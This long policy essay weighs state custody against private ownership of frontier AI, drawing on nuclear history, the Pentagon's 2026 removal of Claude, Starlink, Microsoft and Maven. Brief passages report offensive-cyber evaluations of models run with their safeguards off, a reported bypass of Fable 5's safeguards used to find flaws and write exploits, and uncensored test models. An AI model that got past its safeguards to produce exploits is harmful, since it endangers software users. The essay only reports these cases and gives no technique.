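The only nuclear weapons used in war were held by an elected government. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000, most of them civilians. Defenders of the bombings argue that they ended the war sooner and saved more lives than an invasion would have cost. Critics argue that killing civilians on that scale was wrong whatever it achieved, and that Japan might have surrendered anyway. If the bombings were wrong, state custody did not prevent the misuse, and it gave the bombs to the government that misused them.

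The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clearer case of misuse under state control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its secret work on them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. No private group has attempted anything on that scale, and hardly any could afford to.

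Governments also made plans that they never carried out. Under an American plan called Project Furtherance, commanders could in some circumstances launch "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Tens of millions of Chinese people might have died for something the Soviet Union had done. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended limiting the response to one of the two countries and ruling out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

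### Other explanations for the nuclear record

Physics and cost explain much of why no private group has built a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, most of it spent on the plants that made the material. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a willingness to kill indiscriminately. It made sarin but not a nuclear bomb, although governments guarded both weapons. The most likely reason seems to be that a nuclear bomb is harder to make.

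But scarcity and custody are hard to separate, because one reason terrorists cannot obtain enriched uranium is that governments guard it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, security at its nuclear sites deteriorated and stolen material began to appear on the black market. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of what a simple bomb needs. The appearance of stolen material after security weakened is the best evidence that state custody had been preventing theft.

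Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, may well be why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against one another, and it could also be why no state has used them at all since 1945. It does much less to explain why no private group has used them, because a terrorist group with no territory has less to fear from a counterattack.

Treaties probably did more than state control did to slow the spread of nuclear weapons among states. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections. But a government can keep that promise only if it controls the nuclear material on its territory, through ownership or licences, so the treaty partly depends on state control.

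Luck also helped avert disaster. In November 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on an American warning computer and showed a massive Soviet attack. Blair (2014) discusses the many serious false alarms of this kind and how the policy of launching missiles on warning, before the enemy's arrived, made them so dangerous. He quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded America's strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that the system "powerfully biased" the president towards launching. With so many near misses, the outcome might easily have been different under the same custodians and rules.

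### How much credit custody deserves

The strongest argument for state custody is that no private person has used a nuclear bomb, and the thefts of nuclear material in the 1990s suggest that guards and vaults were a large part of the reason. But custody also worked because the material was rare, required large facilities to produce and could be counted. The same governments, with the same motives, failed to secure anthrax spores that killed people and NSA software that was used in attacks that shut hospitals. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether AI can be confined as uranium was.

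State control deserves some credit for slowing the spread of the bomb, as do treaties and the physicists who withheld their research in 1940. But Fuchs and Khan both took secrets from inside state programmes, which reduces that credit. The NUMEC case suggests that close inspection and accurate accounting of nuclear material matter more than who owns it, and a government can demand both from a private company.

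State custody deserves very little credit for the absence of accidental nuclear detonations. Engineers designed the safety mechanism that prevented a nuclear detonation at Goldsboro, and they could have designed it for any owner. The government also chose to keep thousands of bombs ready for immediate use, which made an accident likely.

State custody cannot have prevented wrongful use by the state, because a state can only misuse a weapon it possesses. Apart from fear of retaliation, the restraint on American leaders after 1945, if there was any, came from the division of power inside the government: a civilian commission that distrusted the generals, a Congress that sent inspectors to Europe, and a president who insisted on locks. Wellerstein's guess that early civilian custody helped to avert a disaster supports dividing control over a weapon, which a government may or may not do when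 it takes a technology away from private companies.

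## How far governments depend on AI firms

The American government could debate nuclear custody internally because it already had the bombs, the factories and the people who knew how to run them. It has copies of some frontier AI models but lacks the means to make more, so its choices depend partly on how much it needs the companies that make them.

A government depends on a vendor when it cannot do without that vendor, or replace it quickly, at an acceptable cost. Every army depends on suppliers to some degree, so useful measures of dependence are how long a replacement takes and what the army loses while it waits.

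### Five ways dependence arises

The simplest risk of depending on an AI firm is that it can cut off access. Companies increasingly sell software and computing power by subscription and keep the machines themselves. Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* that armed forces now rent core functions in this way, and that continuity depends on "the provider's willingness and ability to maintain access". A server outage or an expired licence can stop a system even if nobody intends it. The risk also depends on where a system runs. Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on classified servers, but a cloud company can stop its own servers and a satellite operator can stop its own signal.

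A supplier can also rule out missions through its usage policy, as Anthropic did. This matters less the sooner the military can buy an equally good product elsewhere.

Governments also depend on AI firms for updates. Only the developer can train the next version of a closed model, so a military left with an old copy will fall behind an opponent whose models keep improving. The developer also usually knows the most about how the current version fails.

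Replacing a supplier takes time, mostly to rebuild whatever people have connected to the old model, get security approval for the new one and learn its faults. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that it is "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

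Finally, as skilled people gather in the companies, the government loses the ability to judge what it is buying. In the 1930s the US Navy built about half of its ships itself, so it knew roughly what a cruiser should cost and could tell when a private yard was overcharging. A defence ministry where nobody has trained a large model will struggle to tell whether a price is fair or a technical claim is true.

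Governments still have some ability to assess AI models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which British and American government institutes published a week after the developer announced the model in July 2026. The institutes could measure how well it attacked computer networks. But testing a finished model takes much less expertise than building one, and a government learns little from it about how to build a better one.

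### The long retreat from state production

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the Pentagon's dependence to decisions that long predate AI. During the Second World War, private industry made weapons on terms dictated by government planners, who allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government was contracting out more of its technology development, and this shift accelerated in the 1980s and 1990s. The government gave up much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases because officials expected commercial competition to deliver better technology sooner and for less money.

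According to Toh and Mullins, that mostly failed to happen. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the contractors merged, and costs stayed high as competition shrank. In a 2022 review of the industry, the Pentagon counted 51 main aerospace and defence contractors in the 1990s and five by the time of the review.

Toh and Mullins's best example from AI is the Maven Smart System. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the tools that turn that data into suggested targets. Toh and Mullins therefore think the Pentagon should worry about data as well as models. A ministry can change the model inside such a platform fairly easily, but leaving the platform would mean moving the data and rebuilding the tools.

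This history explains Maven well, since officials could have insisted on owning software that the public paid for. It explains less about foundation models, which companies developed mainly with private money for civilian customers. No government laboratory ever had a frontier model to privatise. If the Pentagon had kept all its engineers, it would probably still be buying models today, although it would be better at it.

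### How long it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic after the company refused the "any lawful use" clause. That decision is an unusually good measure of dependence because governments rarely set a deadline for dropping a supplier they like using.

In February 2026 a US official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The next day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official as predicting "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". The Pentagon was threatening the company at the time, so its officials had little reason to exaggerate how much they needed it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that the Pentagon depended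 on Anthropic, since using the act would have meant that the company was essential to national security, as the District Court noted.

The removal order of 6 March required components to take out Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny. The deadline was therefore 2 September.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | State of the removal |
|---|---|---|
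| 19 March | 13 | Claude still in use, with some staff delaying its replacement |
| 2 September | 180 | Deadline |
| 10 September | 188 | About 90 per cent of classified work moved to other models, according to Emil Michael |
| 30 September | 208 | Michael's new target for finishing |
| 20 October | 228 | Press report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude |

The September figures come from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026), a Spanish news report, put the withdrawal more than a month after the deadline and noted that nobody had explained the delay. If that timing is right, the Pentagon probably missed Michael's target too, unless it finished the work some time before the report came out. The removal took roughly seven months.

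Much of the difficulty of replacing Claude came from what people had built with it. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Maven used many prompts and workflows that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon programmers used Claude Code widely and resented losing it. Other staff had made AI agents to search large amounts of data and could not simply move them to another company's model. Some people went back to doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

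One technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change, and a federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Some of the seven months may therefore reflect people's reluctance to change, so a determined effort to make the replacement would probably take less time.

Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, had warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon took less time, and one likely reason is that it kept Maven and replaced only the model inside it. According to Michael, all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", so the most important military system was not among the last to change.

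OpenAI and xAI filled most of the gap in Maven. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. But in March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the models improved in the six months between their comments. Michael also ran the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he has an interest in the replacement succeeding.

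Another official said in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, lacking agents and connections to other software, which suggests the problem lies more with the portal than with the replacement models.

Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. They are right that outsiders lack the evidence to judge. But their claim that the military was still struggling to remove Claude relies on reports from March and seems out of date.

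### One company and the whole group

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but only with other frontier developers. Its dependence on one company proved costly but temporary. Removing Claude did not reduce its reliance on the few companies that can train a frontier model, a dependence that is much harder to escape.

Physical custody let the military keep using Claude in the war with Iran while it prepared replacements, because the copies ran on government-cleared servers. If Anthropic had run the model on its own machines and had wanted to end service immediately, the Pentagon would have had no frontier model on its classified networks in the first weeks of the war.

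Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely "on one model", even without a dispute with the developer, because any company can fall behind. Buying from several companies protects a government if one of them refuses a request, goes bankrupt or produces a bad model, but it protects less if the companies refuse the same things. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists OpenAI and Google employees among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They acted in a personal capacity, but employees of these companies build the models that the Pentagon turned to.

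Smaller companies can take over some of the work. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders had started calling defence AI startups. These startups may well be able to rebuild tools that ran on Claude, but few could train a frontier model.

The group of cloud companies is even smaller. Hammond-Errey (2026) cites an estimate in *Architectures of AI* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the global cloud infrastructure market. A government could replace every model it uses and still run the new ones on the same three companies' machines. Barrett-Taylor and Ford claim that a platform provider, unlike a mercenary, "cannot simply be dismissed or replaced". That claim is too strong for model developers, since the Pentagon has now dismissed one, but it may hold for cloud providers.

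### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to communicate, stream drone video and direct artillery. Starlink is the clearest case of an army depending on a service that a company can switch off, although it isn't an AI system. No competitor could offer a similar service on that scale.

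The best-known dispute is about Crimea. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast in September 2022, to stop Ukrainian naval drones from attacking the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In both accounts, the head of a company made a decision that affected whether an attack could succeed.

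In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told SpaceX staff to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were already using in battle, which is worse than declining to extend it.

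SpaceX has openly imposed other limits. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. Four months later the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine. A contract gives the customer a stronger claim to continued service, but it cannot prevent a breakdown. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide, including along the Ukrainian front, for about two and a half hours.

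The American military also depends on SpaceX, which now owns xAI and so supplies one of the models that replaced Claude in Maven. A dispute with that one company could put at risk the military's access to a satellite network, a frontier model and many of the rockets that launch military satellites.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was on servers in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the journalists that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

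Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate the Guardian's report. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company had applied that principle around the world for two decades.

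What Microsoft knew is disputed. The Guardian reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had met the unit's commander in 2021 and supported moving sensitive data to the cloud, but Microsoft said Nadella had not known what the data would be. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and billing, and had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft therefore had only an indirect view of how the unit used its services, and journalists had to alert it.

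Microsoft's withdrawal seems to have had little effect on Unit 8200. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal did not damage the military's capabilities. Officials have a reason to say this, but the quick move makes the claim believable. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work.

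The case therefore provides evidence for both sides of the argument about private ownership. The company enforced a limit that Israel's government had not imposed on surveillance that many people would consider abusive. But the company could not stop the surveillance, because the unit could turn to another provider.

### Google's exit from Project Maven

Google was the main industry partner in Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage, when it began in 2017. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June a senior executive told staff that Google would not seek another contract when the current one ended in 2019.

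Google let the contract run to its end, though people, including Toh and Mullins, often describe this as a withdrawal. That gave the Pentagon most of a year to find a replacement. Google's management told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked internal emails suggested that it was worth at least $15 million and that Google hoped for far more later.

Palantir took over Google's Maven work, and Microsoft and Amazon later won Maven contracts too. Google's refusal hardly slowed the Pentagon's use of AI and may have increased its dependence on a single company, since Palantir now owns the platform central to American targeting. The refusal had only a modest lasting effect on Google. The company published principles in June 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025 and supplied the first model on GenAI.mil ten months later.

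The episode shows how much a company depends on its own staff. Google's leaders wanted the contract, and no law or usage policy prohibited it.

### States without a frontier developer

A country without a frontier AI company depends on foreign companies and on the governments that regulate them. Its defence ministry may have an excellent contract with an American supplier and still lose the service if the US government tells the supplier to stop providing it.

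In March 2025, during a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelensky, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images from the American company Maxar, which Ukraine received through a US government programme. It restored access within about a week. The previous month, Reuters had reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink unless Ukraine signed a deal over its minerals. Elon Musk said the report was false. Even an empty threat to cut off Starlink would have been hard for Ukraine to ignore.

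Hammond-Errey, writing from Australia, worries about the influence companies have over smaller states. A company that provides a country's cloud, data and communications could withdraw them during a crisis, or offer better terms to a government that does what it wants. She argues that this leaves smaller states less free to decide whether to go to war. Her argument is mainly about what companies could do. Starlink is the obvious example of a company using this power, but it affected how Ukraine fought more than whether it fought.

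Few countries can avoid depending on AI firms by training their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by between two and three and a half each year. A country that built a competitive model this year would therefore have to spend far more next year to keep up. They also say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

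Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, since nobody can recall a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. The July assessment of Kimi K3 suggests how much capability a country gives up by relying on one. The testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it about 20 times on average. Another test required 32 steps to break fully into a simulated company network. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get all of that advantage.

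Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid depending on the United States may end up depending on China for newer versions. China could restrict its companies' future releases, just as the United States has restricted some of Anthropic's.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States long kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although most European governments were American allies. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a navigation system remains useful for decades, while an expensive AI model may be out of date within a year. Building a national alternative therefore makes less sense for AI.

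### What the American government can do to its AI companies

The American government also has power over the companies, and can stop one of them from selling its best product almost overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including those living in the United States.

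Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 stopped in the middle of tasks at companies that had built it into their daily work. Government users in allied countries also lost access, without warning and usually with no right to compensation. President Emmanuel Macron of France said European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

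On 26 June a further letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialised model. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The episode lasted 19 days. Legal commentators described it as the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on chip shipments or transfers of weights. Officials had published no criteria for the decision.

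The government might do this again. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. A company that can refuse a contract term the Pentagon wants still needs customers for its models, and the government can make it very difficult to sell to them.

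But stopping a company is much easier than replacing it. The government shut down Fable 5 worldwide in a day, but it needed about seven months and help from Anthropic's competitors to get Claude off its own networks. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, and a blacklist can keep it from the military, but neither gives officers a better model. If the government used these powers so often that investors or researchers left the industry, it would damage the suppliers its armed forces rely on.

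Officials may need the companies' help to know when to act. The method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards reportedly let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If the warning did come from Amazon, the government acted on another AI company's advice when it used its strongest power over Anthropic. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company.

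## What state custody would cost in capability and in unchecked power

The American government could end its dependence on AI companies by making frontier models itself, either in a new public laboratory or by taking over an existing company. It could then decide what to train next, but its models would probably be weaker, at least for a while. Some critics of state custody worry more that the government would hold a very powerful technology that hardly anyone could refuse to help it use.

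### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear custody worked partly because a bomb needs a scarce material that a government can lock up. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that frontier training takes many thousands of these chips, which makes a project fairly easy to detect, though they warn that this could change. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

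The Atomic Energy Commission could own all the country's fissile material in 1946 because hardly anybody else had a use for it. AI chips have millions of civilian users, which is why Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison. According to The Cairo Review, he said that his chips go into video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. He would lose a lot of money if governments treated chips like uranium, but he is right about the range of uses. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a government that took today's supply would have to keep buying more.

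The finished model is even harder to guard. Its weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft as they could with a missing bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A bomb can also serve much of its purpose inside a vault, because it deters enemies who know it is there. A model is useful only when people or machines use it, so its custodian has to connect it to thousands of users, any of whom might let a thief in.

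Secrecy would also achieve less, because anyone can already download capable AI models. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, sees this as an opportunity for the state, which can hold an open-weight model without depending on its supplier. His example is gpt-oss, two models OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained test versions not to refuse dangerous requests, to see what an attacker could do with them. But nuclear custody kept the bomb out of private hands, which open weights cannot do for AI.

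Grogan also argues that expensive training no longer gives much of an advantage. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost under $6 million to train, but that figure excludes earlier experiments and chip purchases. Open models also still lag in at least one area that matters to a military, as Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in the July 2026 hacking tests. A state that relied on open models would have full custody of them, but they would be less capable than the best closed models.

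### Who would pay for the next model

AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, whereas the atomic bomb had one purpose and one customer. Investors pay for new data centres because they expect those sales to grow. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported how much the largest technology companies plan to invest this year. The table compares their plans with some government figures.

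| Spending | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending in 2026 | About 220 billion |
| Alphabet, capital spending in 2026 | Up to 205 billion |
| Microsoft, capital spending in 2026 | About 170 billion |
| Meta, capital spending in 2026 | Up to 145 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | 13.4 billion |
| Ceilings of the Pentagon's four agreements with AI developers, 2025 | 0.8 billion |
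| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's money | Roughly 35 billion |

Together the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, nearly as much as the entire US defence budget and about 55 times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems. This comparison exaggerates the gap in AI spending, because the companies' figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the Pentagon's leave out secret programmes. But most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other vehicles, so it requested much less for AI models.

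The government could afford to train one frontier model. Grogan quotes Amodei's 2024 forecast that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, less than the Navy's newest aircraft carrier. But the government would need a new model every year or so, with no customers to share the cost.

This is a strong argument against building a public rival from nothing. It is weaker against a takeover, since the data centres would still exist and the company could keep selling to the public. But the government would then be running a commercial business with many foreign customers. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some of them would probably leave if Washington owned their supplier.

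### The competence–control trade-off

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025), Andrea Johansen and Andreas Kruck, political scientists in Munich, offer a general explanation of why governments keep changing their minds about how to handle these companies. They argue that a government uses outside experts because they know more than it does, and that experts are good partly because they are independent. A government therefore can't maximize both competence and control. Tight control makes experts easier to direct but less useful, while loose control lets them make a poor effort, or develop and use the technology in ways the government dislikes.

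Johansen and Kruck distinguish four ways a government can control experts, based on whether it gives orders backed by penalties or offers incentives, and whether it builds its own capacity or writes rules for others. They think a government's choice depends mainly on how fast the technology is changing and how intense its rivalry is with other powers. Fast change makes it rely more on companies and inclines it to leave them alone, while strong rivalry makes it want to take command.

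| Mode of control | What the government does | Technological change | Rivalry | When the US relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own money and staff with those of companies | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary guidelines and enforces little | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
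| Hard regulation | Buys from companies under strict rules, with monitoring and penalties | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

They tested the theory on American policy towards autonomous weapons. In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on defence as China, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked alongside companies and universities. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 without producing the general artificial intelligence it had aimed for. Companies pulled ahead in the 2000s, and the Pentagon mostly let them. The Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, but struggled to supervise the company and eventually cancelled the programme.

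By 2015 America was spending 3.7 times as much as China on defence, down from about seven times as much five years earlier. The Pentagon responded by trying to build more of its own capacity. It gave its research agencies more money and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work. The results disappointed almost everyone. Staff lacked expertise, and companies were better at hiring people who had it. The Navy set out to develop a combat drone, changed the requirements several times and ended up with a drone that refuels other aircraft.

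In the early 2020s the government went back to the companies, giving them more contracts but also imposing more rules. It banned exports of advanced chips to China, made a list of approved drones and stopped agencies from buying Chinese drones. Each earlier policy change had produced complaints that led to the next, so Johansen and Kruck doubt this arrangement will last either.

Four periods in one country are a small test of the theory, and the dating of the third is questionable. Johansen and Kruck call technological change in the mid to late 2010s "moderate", mainly because the number of AI patents levelled off. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. To show how fast AI was moving by the early 2020s, Johansen and Kruck say the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months, but OpenAI had published the same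 figure in 2018 for the years since 2012. If change was already fast in the late 2010s, the theory would have wrongly predicted hard regulation then.

The basic trade-off still seems sound, and state custody is an extreme form of centralised capacity-building. On this theory, it sacrifices the most capability when the technology is changing fast, because the government gives up the companies' expertise when it is most valuable. The Pentagon's failure in the 2010s is only modest evidence for this, because the Pentagon created a coordinating office and some research budgets but never tried anything like a national laboratory for frontier AI.

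### What a seizure might destroy

A government could try to keep the expertise by seizing a company that has it. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the expertise might not survive the seizure. Unlike a steel mill, jhallard says, these companies have no fixed recipe. They rely on luck, unwritten knowledge and the judgement of a few researchers, many of whom are already rich and can leave whenever they like. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet in early 2026 it still had not caught up with the leading companies.

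The essay imagines the government putting more and more pressure on Anthropic:

1. The government wins access to the current model on its own terms, but within three months better models are available.
2. It gets the next model too, and finds that refusals are part of the weights.
3. After a legal fight, it forces the company to retrain the model without them. The work takes twice as long as usual, because staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork.
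4. Three or four important researchers leave, and reorganising their teams slows down everyone else.
5. Investors take fright, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already promised to buy.
6. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and development slows further.

In a thought experiment where every step goes badly, the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Events in 2026 partly tested this. The government blacklisted Anthropic and then stopped sales of the company's best public model for 19 days, yet Anthropic was still making some of the world's strongest models at the end of the year. But officials never tried to run the company. They attacked it from outside over principles that many of its staff shared, which may have made researchers more loyal.

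Security clearances are a more concrete obstacle. Grogan points out that AI companies depend on researchers who move between countries, and who are therefore hard to clear for secret work. He thinks a company would need years to rebuild around staff who could qualify. The government seems to have recognized this problem in June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its export order after two weeks.

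jhallard also gives the best reason to think the cost of a seizure will fall. AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one with 15 executives supervising automated research would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to handle executives, whom they can replace, sue or regulate. A patient government might therefore wait until there were few people left who could walk out.

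### Why China steers its companies

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles to taking over an AI company than America's would, but it has not done so. The Cairo Review attributes this partly to the powers China's government already has. The government can require companies to register their models, review their security, decide who gets computing power, direct state-owned companies to work with them and give them informal instructions. It is also building large public computing centres that private developers can use. A government with these powers can usually get what it wants without changing who owns the company.

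The other reason is that a takeover could ruin the companies the government took over. China's leading developers rely on young engineers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition between cities. Official plans devote much space to pay, attracting talent and letting people move between companies and research institutes, which suggests officials know they cannot get frontier AI by giving orders. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

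According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might go further if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if developers moved their computing abroad, or if there were a serious accident, a political scandal, a war or crisis over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough. Even then, the Review predicts that Beijing would tighten licences and compel government access before any formal seizure.

It also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. That is open to dispute, since a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. However, an army can use an open-weight model without its developer's help, so military use alone wouldn't show that the developer is deeply involved.

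China's choice not to seize its AI companies is good evidence that seizure has serious drawbacks, because the usual explanations for American restraint, such as courts and shareholders' rights, apply much less there. But it does little to support private ownership as Anthropic understands it, since Beijing can leave the companies in private hands because it doesn't expect them to refuse its demands.

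### The reply from the Manhattan Project

Supporters of custody can answer that the American government has led the world in difficult technology before. The Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, including many of the best physicists alive. Some of the most important were refugees from Europe, so a secret project can employ foreign scientists, although one of those refugees, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union. After the war, the government's weapons laboratories stayed at the frontier of bomb design for decades.

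Secret agencies have sometimes been ahead in software and mathematics too. By 1974, three people at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, had worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics published the idea two years later without knowing about the British work.

These examples show that a state can attract brilliant people and keep them productive. But the wartime physicists believed they were racing Hitler, and no company was offering them a fortune to do the same work. Many of the leading scientists at Los Alamos left within months of Japan's surrender. The physicists also had a fixed goal, since a bomb that worked in 1945 would still work in 1950, while the AI frontier keeps moving.

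For the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and hired companies to build and run many of them, rather than seizing the companies. The chemical company du Pont, which the Nye Committee had investigated a few years earlier, built the plutonium works in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A state programme could probably produce very good models if it had willing researchers, willing contractors and a war to win, but a hostile takeover in peacetime would have none of those advantages.

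### Fewer people who can refuse

Even a state programme that matched the best companies would raise the question of who could stop the government from misusing it. A leader who wants to break the law needs soldiers to carry out the orders, officials to keep the records and companies to supply the equipment, and any of them may refuse. A company's right to refuse is only one of these checks, but a government that held its own AI could need less help from all three groups.

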